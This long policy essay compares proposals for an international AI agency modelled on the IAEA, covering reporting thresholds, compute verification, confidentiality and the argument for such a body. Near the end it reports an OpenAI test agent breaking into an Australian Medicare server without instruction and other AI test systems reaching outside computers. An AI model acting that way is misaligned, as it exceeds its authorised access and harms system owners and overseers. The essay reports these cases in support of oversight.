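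*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., July 2023) divided the work among four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership would spread access to AI, and a research project would work on safety. Ho and colleagues left open how far the monitoring should go, from self-reporting to on-site inspections. They separated the functions partly because some conflict. For example, an organisation that spreads powerful models to more countries makes it harder for another to prevent misuse.

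### Belfield's agency

Belfield's International AI Agency is the most detailed proposal for an AI agency with the IAEA's mix of functions. It would set standards, monitor compliance and share benefits, and governments would build it up in stages.

National laws come first. A developer would have to notify its government before a training run above 10^26 FLOP, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Operators of the largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers were using their chips. Over time, governments could require a risk assessment before such a run, and later permission from a national regulator.

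The agency would start by comparing what companies publish with what they promised and with the findings of government testing institutes. It would then try remote monitoring of chips and, later, audits inside data centres. To give countries a reason to cooperate, Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. His agency would therefore check companies and sites and also certify governments, as the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would.

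Belfield expected the threshold to rise so that it covered only a few models. Even at 10^26 FLOP, it would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which MIRI's draft would have banned outright. The American part of Belfield's plan also relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked six months before the paper appeared online.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb's initiative of 21 September 2026 has more political support than any of these designs but much less detail. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that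 could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two people, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the call at its launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the call does not create an agency or define the thresholds.

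Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take it up, since both groups are smaller and more focused. A body that grew out of either group might move faster, but most countries would have no seat.

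### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Threshold | Checks | Methods or energy named | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Developers | Use of compute and energy | A level of capability or resources, no number | Inspections, audits, tests | Energy | Eventually |
| Guterres, June 2023 | Not specified | Not specified | None | Not specified | Neither | Not specified |
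| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Developers or states | Compliance with standards | None | From self-reporting to inspections | Neither | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | States | How they regulate AI | For the organisation to decide | Audits of national regulators | Neither | Through trade restrictions |
| Belfield, 2024–25 | Developers and data-centre operators, to governments | Planned runs, security, test results, use of chips | 10^26 FLOP | Remote monitoring, later audits | Neither | Under national law |
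| MIRI, November 2025 | Developers | Training code, compute, access to data | 10^22 FLOP, with a ban above 10^24 | Inspectors, cameras, power measurements | Methods; inspectors measure power | By treaty |
| Støre and Stubb, September 2026 | Companies and governments | Safety protocols, serious incidents | A level of capability, no number | Independent evaluators | Neither | No |

MIRI's draft and Belfield's plan would compel developers to report, if governments adopted them. The agency OpenAI proposed would eventually have done so too. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, governments would have to pass their own reporting laws to keep their access to trade. Guterres's remark and the Norwegian-Finnish call are only invitations for governments to consider an institution.

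No proposal in the table would make developers report both training methods and energy use. MIRI asks for the training code because it wants to stop particular kinds of training, and OpenAI mentioned energy because large projects use a lot of it. The environmental case for reporting has had almost no influence on the design of the proposed agencies.

Accascina has suggested starting much smaller, with a standing UN unit that would evaluate frontier models before release, using staff and computers the UN already has. Companies would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American government institutes to include the unit. The unit would cost little and need no treaty, and a company could withdraw at any time.

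### What the heads of AI companies asked for in 2026

Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman said the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports.

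These requests are narrower than the agency Altman described three years earlier, which would have tracked compute and energy use. An agency that tracked compute could learn of a large project while it was still under way, whereas an incident report is made only after something has gone wrong.

Amodei asked for agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted serious incidents to be reported. His request for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models was closer to the IAEA's work. Neither man is reported to have asked for an ongoing requirement to declare training runs.

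Other company heads are less interested in international control. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, took a middle position at a summit in Barbados in November. He said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries.

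### The United States

The American government opposes a global regulator and has objected to much weaker bodies too. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, and only Paraguay voted with it. Its representative called the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although neither has regulatory power.

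In his September speech to the General Assembly, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices.

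The administration's alternative is a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. An outside auditor could learn a lot about a company's training methods, but the accord is not legally enforceable and doesn't involve an international body.

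An AI agency would make little difference without the United States, even if most other countries joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so the United States would have to pass the law requiring them to declare their training runs at home. Other governments could still impose requirements on companies that sell in their markets, as the EU does.

### China and the talks with Washington

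At the Security Council meeting, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has grown from 29 signatory countries at launch to 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). Russia's government approved the founding agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November.

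The organisation will help its members exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. It therefore resembles the part of the IAEA that shares benefits. Klerk.ru's account of the organisation's functions includes no declarations or inspections. The members could add a reporting duty later, but China is the only one of them known to have several frontier developers.

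The United States and China also talk to each other directly. Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Axios reported that the American government then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Nothing announced in September obliges either country to tell the other about training runs.

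Still, an agreement between these two governments alone would cover most of the world's frontier developers. The first agreements to limit nuclear arsenals were likewise made between Washington and Moscow rather than through the IAEA. Under a two-country AI agreement, other countries would have to trust whatever the two governments chose to tell them.

### The Paris call

French President Emmanuel Macron held an online meeting with governments and companies on 9 November 2026. According to Libnanews (2026), the developers who signed the resulting text agreed to share information about known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Their evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and the results would go into a public directory unless sensitive.

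Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties, so disclosure under the call is voluntary. The directory would also hold test results, which a developer could publish without disclosing how it trained the model.

The governments had different aims. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027, while Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

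Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before entering a market. If the EU wrote that into law, a company would have to comply or give up its European customers.

### Guterres's framework and the General Assembly

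On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. dpa-AFX quotes a weaker call for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which they could fulfil by holding a single meeting.

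According to WAM (2026), Guterres called at the summit for comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and more openness about near misses. He also said that no single model would suit every country. These proposals amount to standards and incident reports with an independent check on them, and fall far short of the IAEA-like agency he favoured in 2023. None of the reported requests covers training methods, and the energy disclosures he sought in June are separate and voluntary.

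The participants' own appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mostly about sharing benefits. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in developing countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips so that every country would have some computing power. Many governments care more about sharing benefits than about inspections, and an agency that offered them no benefits would probably struggle to get their votes.

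The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could host the discussions, but it can't negotiate a treaty. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the General Assembly designed the Dialogue as an informal forum and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget. The paper proposes using the Dialogue to prepare a roadmap that governments could then negotiate, with a common framework for testing frontier models and minimum rules on documentation and disclosure. These rules could eventually include a reporting threshold, though the paper doesn't set one.

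*UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The second will take place in New York in 2027 and will probably be the only other meeting before Guterres's deadline in November of that year.

A recent vote shows how hard it would be to reach a binding agreement in the General Assembly. Russia proposed the draft resolution on non-military AI that divided an Assembly committee in November. The draft warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI and called for developing countries to have wider access, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). (Vedomosti gives 42 abstentions, not the 47 that EconoTimes reported.) Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, complained that Western states had opposed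 even a simple text. Some may have objected more to its sponsor than to its contents, but a treaty on AI reporting would have to overcome the same rivalries.

### Who will succeed Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so any later work on his framework will fall to someone else. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) describes building on his AI initiatives as a key task for the next secretary-general.

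The Security Council has to recommend a candidate to the General Assembly. That takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes for and four against, but two of the four were from permanent members, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes for and five against, one of them from a permanent member.

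Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, is the IAEA's director general and would be well placed to judge the comparison with his agency. He received only seven votes in favour, however, and three permanent members opposed him, according to Khaleej Times' *UN chief race* (2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to consider a caretaker if it couldn't agree. On 2 December, with the Council still deadlocked, Guterres called it "absolutely essential" to choose a successor as soon as possible, according to dnoticias.pt's *Guterres considera "absolutamente essencial" rápida selecção de sucessor* (2026). A caretaker would have little authority to press the permanent members for an AI framework that at least one of them has already rejected.

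## Checking AI reports without exposing secrets

AI developers calculate their own compute figures, and regulators have no independent way to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary testing agreements. None of them included a technical method for confirming a reported figure or detecting an unreported run.

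Unchecked declarations have failed badly before. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme until defectors exposed it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several security agreements, concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, perhaps including visits to data centres and access to code.

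### Four things to confirm

The most detailed plan for checking AI declarations is in a RAND working paper that Baker and colleagues published in July 2025. Companies would declare which large groups of AI chips they own and how they used those chips. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, so most universities and small firms would have nothing to declare.

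Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

- The declared work took place as described. If a developer says that a certain run produced a certain model, it did.
- The declared work followed the rules. For instance, the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large group of undeclared chips.

Baker and colleagues adapted this list from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. They added the check on rules because an honest declaration can still describe a forbidden training run. The system is only as good as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding undeclared chips, a government that knew this could use undeclared chips and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

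Inspectors would sensibly start by comparing a company's declared list of chips with the chips in its racks, because a statement about how the company used them means little until someone knows how many it has. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors would follow random samples from factory to destruction, confirming each chip's owner and location.

Shipping papers alone are not enough, because they can be falsified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a smuggling network used falsified papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Together they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two months at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

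### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each layer could in principle confirm all four claims on its own, so inspectors could still check the claims if one layer failed.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Today's chips are probably not secure enough |
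| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power draw and similar signals, and trusted computers compare them with the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
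| Interviews | Inspectors ask staff an agreed set of questions | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own agents and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need no new hardware. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These numbers may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

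The technical layers will take much longer. If the security features in existing chips turned out to be inadequate, replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Sensors and taps could be added to many existing machines, but a precise system might need one for nearly every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. But nobody has built most of these systems or tested them against a determined government, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

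### Why the plan counts chips

Training also requires electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people, and an inspectorate could try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues chose chips because they are fairly specific to large-scale AI and take up a lot of space.

Specificity matters because inspectors who track a general-purpose resource have to look into a lot of unrelated activity. To account for a region's electricity, they would need to know how much its factories, hospitals and railways use. Space matters because large things are hard to overlook. Ten thousand AI chips fill a building and need heavy cooling. A new training algorithm fits on a memory stick, so inspectors would have to search every computer a company owned to establish that it had no undeclared algorithms.

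An international reporting system based only on training methods or only on energy use would leave gaps, which counts against relying on either alone. If an agency collected only descriptions of training methods, it could test the ones it received but could not tell how many were missing. Electricity figures alone would let it find large sites, but it would then have to work out what each one did.

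Information about training methods and energy use is still useful once an inspectorate has an account of the chips. Inspectors can examine the methods behind each declared run and use power readings to test whether the declared runs explain how busy the chips were.

Counting chips becomes less effective over time. Chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, so a capability that takes thousands of chips today may take a few hundred later. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to oversee the newest models for long enough that governments can prepare defences. They don't expect it to keep any particular capability out of reach indefinitely.

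### Which IAEA tools carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. Its criteria are technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between countries, political support and the time required. Many of the tools measure nuclear material or radiation, so they have no direct use for AI. Krawec discusses three others in detail.

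The open-source database is the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media twice a day for items about nuclear technology, and software tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. A version for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government.

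Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can report to the IAEA more often than their agreements require, or share extra information, such as details of trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI companies similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add test results and cases of misuse, but they can also stop reporting at any time.

A nuclear plant's physical inventory list records the type, quantity, form and location of every batch of material the plant holds. A data centre could list its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling in the same way, but Krawec gives this measure a low rating because no international body can compel a company to provide such a list.

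These ratings measure how soon someone could start using each tool. The order would be nearly reversed if they measured how much assurance each tool provides. A public database can't show what a company has trained in secret. The plan by Baker and colleagues is based on a hardware list that inspectors can check on site, and the reason for that list's low rating would disappear if governments created the agency.

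Other IAEA practices carry over to AI in part. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras in data centres to show that nobody has moved chips or tampered with monitoring equipment, and visits during construction to confirm that a building matches its declared design. Environmental sampling can reveal nuclear work from a few particles. The nearest equivalent Ansari finds for AI is power monitoring, which is far less specific.

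Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects, while plutonium can stick to pipes. But accounting for every chip provides less assurance. If all the plutonium is in storage, none of it is in a bomb, whereas a data centre can use its declared chips for a forbidden training run without moving any of them.

### What is ready and what is years away

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures for readiness, some of them at more than one level depending on the version. The main ones are:

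| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage and billing records, rough power monitoring, recognition of training at cooperative sites, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, software that confirms a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant compute counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, secure enclosures that monitor chips, off-switches |
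| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start without cryptographic approval from several governments |

One near-term measure checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

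Compute counters are much further off. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its software. A counter that a foreign government could trust would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had started in 2026, these counters would be widespread by 2032 at the earliest and possibly not until 2034. Ansari warns that the chance to require such features may pass between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and training becomes easier to spread over many sites.

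Domestic regulators could manage with the measures that exist today, but a treaty between rivals needs more. Ansari puts six measures at the core of treaty verification. Physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain are largely available, but the other four still need research. These assessments are one engineer's reading of published work, so secret government or company projects may be further along.

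Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that couldn't yet rely on counters inside chips could send inspectors into data centres. That would let checking begin years earlier, but the inspectors would see much more of a company's work.

### The secrecy problem

Anyone who reads a training method can remember it and use it elsewhere, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to take any. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the method behind R1-Zero, which it had developed through an expensive research programme. Within a week, researchers in Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a simple number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. DeepSeek chose to publish, but a method leaked from a confidential report would spread just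 as easily.

A model is easier to protect than the method used to make it because the model is so much larger. DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The 400-word account of training in the EU's Model Documentation Form would take up about 2.5 kilobytes. An inspectorate that let only a few kilobytes leave a secure room could be confident that nobody had taken the model, but those kilobytes could contain the most valuable ideas behind it.

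An international body that stored full descriptions from every frontier developer would make the risk from theft much worse. A thief who broke into it would get every developer's methods, rather than just one company's, and could compare what each rival had tried. States would have as much reason as companies to steal the files, and some would have their own nationals on the staff.

Lists of chips and sites are less dangerous to disclose. A rival can't build a better model from a list of serial numbers, although companies might object to revealing how fast they are expanding. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though that information could have helped an attacker.

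### How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets

The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and its standard safeguards agreement allows only officials who need a state's confidential information to see it. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises and have inspectors study them there, as long as they remain available for further examination. An AI agency could use the same rule for training methods, which would remove much of the danger of a central archive.

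Managed access lets inspectors enter a place while its owner controls part of what they see. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can arrange this to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. The arrangement must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material.

The IAEA faced this problem with centrifuges, whose design is a commercial secret and could also help a country build a bomb. In the early 1980s it agreed with the countries that had the technology that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. Brazil went further in 2004 and put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would see the pipes and valves but not the centrifuges themselves. The inspectors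 needed to track the uranium going in and out, and this access was enough to do that.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants as well as weapons stores, so it regularly handles company secrets. Under an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it sorts confidential information into three levels of protection, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A commission of independent experts can settle disputes over breaches. However, the OPCW isn't liable for damage if an employee leaks a company's secret, so the company would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

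The convention also describes managed access in unusual detail. During a challenge inspection, which one member can demand of another at short notice, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit inspectors to a random sample of rooms, which they choose. It can also limit chemical tests to checking for substances listed in the treaty, and inspectors have software that reports only those matches. A state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, so these rules have been tested mainly in exercises.

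### Leaks and break-ins

Both organisations have lost information. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the IAEA, taken from an old server. In 2016 the Associated Press revealed parts of a confidential uranium enrichment plan that Iran had given the agency. A diplomat supplied the document, which suggests that governments with access to an agency's files can be as great a risk as its staff.

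In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for hacking its Wi-Fi network. A year later, an internal assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked, and an OPCW inquiry found that two former staff members had breached confidentiality rules.

Inspectors can also be spies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN commission disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The commission was separate from the IAEA and the OPCW, but the story gave every government that disliked inspections a good argument against them.

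No company is known to have lost an important manufacturing secret in any of these cases. That is mildly encouraging for AI, but a thief would have much more to gain from the training methods of every frontier developer than from a chemical plant's production records.

### Confirming a claim without seeing the model

Secrets are safer if the inspectorate never holds them. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure weapons plutonium inside a sealed container. The detector's readings would reveal a lot about the weapon's design, but the inspector would see only a light, green if the container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium and red if it didn't. The three never put the system into use.

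The AI version that Baker and colleagues describe is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectorate supplies the computers and makes sure they work as intended. The developer controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves. The cluster can take in large amounts of data but gives out only a short answer.

Inspectors could use the cluster to check that a training run took place as declared. The developer divides the run into, say, 1,000 segments, saves a checkpoint at the end of each, and gives the inspectors a hash of every checkpoint. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. This commits the developer to its account of the run before it knows which segments the inspectors will test.

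The inspectors pick 60 segments at random. The developer loads the relevant checkpoints, data and code into the cluster, which confirms the codes, repeats the calculations and compares the results. If 5% of the segments were false, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. If the 60 segments make up 6% of a 10^25 FLOP run, repeating them takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20 days on 1,000 H100s at the speed of Llama 3.1. The inspectors would learn that the declared run was genuine and how much compute it took, but nothing about the data or the code.

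Computers don't always add numbers in the same order, so a repeated calculation matches the original only approximately. The cluster has to allow for small differences, and researchers have not yet proved that such a test is secure. Ansari lists the test among the measures that still need research.

Confidential computing provides similar protection inside a chip. The developer and the inspectorate each send encrypted data to a program they have both read, and the hardware lets only that program decrypt it. The chip then signs the result. A developer could use this to show that a model had passed a test without revealing the model to the inspectorate or seeing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute tried a version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Ansari, however, the technology did not yet work across many chips at once, and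 a frontier training run uses thousands.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that convinces someone a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The inspectorate could use one without trusting any hardware. Researchers have applied such proofs to individual tests of models, but proving a whole training run this way would take far too much computing.

All of these techniques require someone to write the question in advance. They can check whether a run on a cluster exceeded 10^25 FLOP or whether the training data included certain documents, but they can't easily detect whether anything about the method is worrying. They would probably have missed the one-sentence change of prompt in Anthropic's experiment on cheating.

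Open-ended questions need an expert who can follow up on the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that human auditors could work in isolation and report only limited information, or that AI systems could read the material and then have their memory wiped. Baker and colleagues aren't sure when AI systems will be reliable enough for this. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

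### Accounting for the 100 MW site

The hypothetical developer with a 100 MW data centre declared one run of 10^25 FLOP, which on H100s would use about 11 GWh including cooling. Suppose the electricity meter recorded 700 GWh for the year, which leaves more than 98% unexplained. With an inventory of the chips and access to the developer's records, inspectors could draw up an account like this one:

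| Use | GWh | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 11 | Hashes of checkpoints, with random segments repeated on a trusted cluster |
| Answering users | 350 | Stored samples of requests and answers, some of them run again on the declared model |
| Experiments and smaller runs | 210 | Records of each job, tested in the same way as the declared run |
| Customers renting chips | 85 | Billing records, compared with the customers' own declarations |
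| Idle chips and repairs | 30 | Power sensors and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 14 | None |

The records of experiments would also show whether the developer had carried out twenty undeclared runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Together, those runs would use about 114 GWh, more than half of the energy in that row.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing samples of requests and answers would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a model. User privacy is a bigger difficulty, so they suggest storing the data only briefly and in the country it came from.

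The unexplained 14 GWh is only 2% of the total, but it could power a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It might be a hidden run or the sum of many small errors, and the 3 kg missing from the invented plutonium plant is ambiguous in the same way. If the whole account were uncertain by 5%, or 35 GWh, the margin would be large enough for three runs the size of the declared one. Sensors and records of this quality could therefore rule out a secret project that used a third of the site, but not one just above the EU's threshold.

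Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors respond to a doubtful result in steps. The inspectors would first ask the developer to explain the gap, which might come from a forgotten batch of test jobs. If the explanation didn't account for the gap, they could look more closely at the weeks or machines where it arose, then request more detail than a pass or fail from the trusted cluster. In an extreme case, they could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation, which would be very expensive for a company with paying customers.

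To find a training run on chips the developer had rented elsewhere, the inspectorate would need the other data centre's owner to declare the developer as a customer. It could then compare the two companies' reports, as the IAEA does for shipments between nuclear plants.

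## The argument for an IAEA-style body, premise by premise

Inspectors who worked like this would cost a lot and see much of a company's business, so their supporters have to show that they are worth it. The full argument for an IAEA-style body has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can do serious harm across borders.
2. Rivals will hold back only if each can see what the others are doing.
3. AI depends on an input that inspectors can count, as they count fissile material.
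4. An international body would achieve something that national regulators couldn't achieve by exchanging information.
5. The leading states would join, and breaking the rules would have consequences.

### Harm across borders

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then got the Medicare server to run its commands without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

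The hacked website held no patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By comparison, a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed data on about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and Anthropic disclosed that systems it was testing had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Biometric Update. These incidents are good evidence that a mistake in one country can lead to a break-in in another, but weak evidence of serious harm. The Medicare case is still worrying because nobody had told the agent to break in, and someone who wanted patient records could give a similar agent that order.

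Wasil notes that governments at the first global AI safety summit, in 2023, recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". But he adds that governments founded the IAEA after atomic bombs had been used in war, whereas experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new generation of models will provide evidence on the remaining questions. This reply is more convincing for dangers that testers know to look for, such as help with biological weapons, than for an AI agent that does something nobody expected.

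### Would a report have warned Australia?

An energy report would not have warned Australia. If the agent had called its model 10,000 times and each call had used as much electricity as Google's typical text prompt, the whole episode would have taken 2.4 kWh, which a 100 MW data centre uses in less than a tenth of a second.

If a report on training methods had said that the developer rewarded agents for finding answers and didn't penalise them for getting around blocks, an expert could have predicted this kind of behaviour, though not the target or the date. A report on the test conditions would have been more informative. Biometric Update points out that the risk from an agent depends on its passwords, tools and network access as well as on the model. An official who knew that OpenAI was running agents on the open internet without the usual safeguards would have had reason to ask who was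 monitoring them.

OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for weeks. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If OpenAI had filed a declaration in July, it would have omitted the incident in good faith.

OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September it emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had run from 12 August, Australia would have received the notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier. The incident therefore supports prompt incident reports much more strongly than regular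 reports on training or electricity.

### Seeing what rivals do

Suppose two countries can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. The table gives invented scores for how much one of them values each outcome:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected score is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is above two thirds. An agency that raised the country's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore change its decision without threatening anyone. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, hopes for something like this. He argues that if auditors checked everyone with very large amounts of computing power against a few minimum standards, nobody would have to abandon all caution for fear of falling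 behind.

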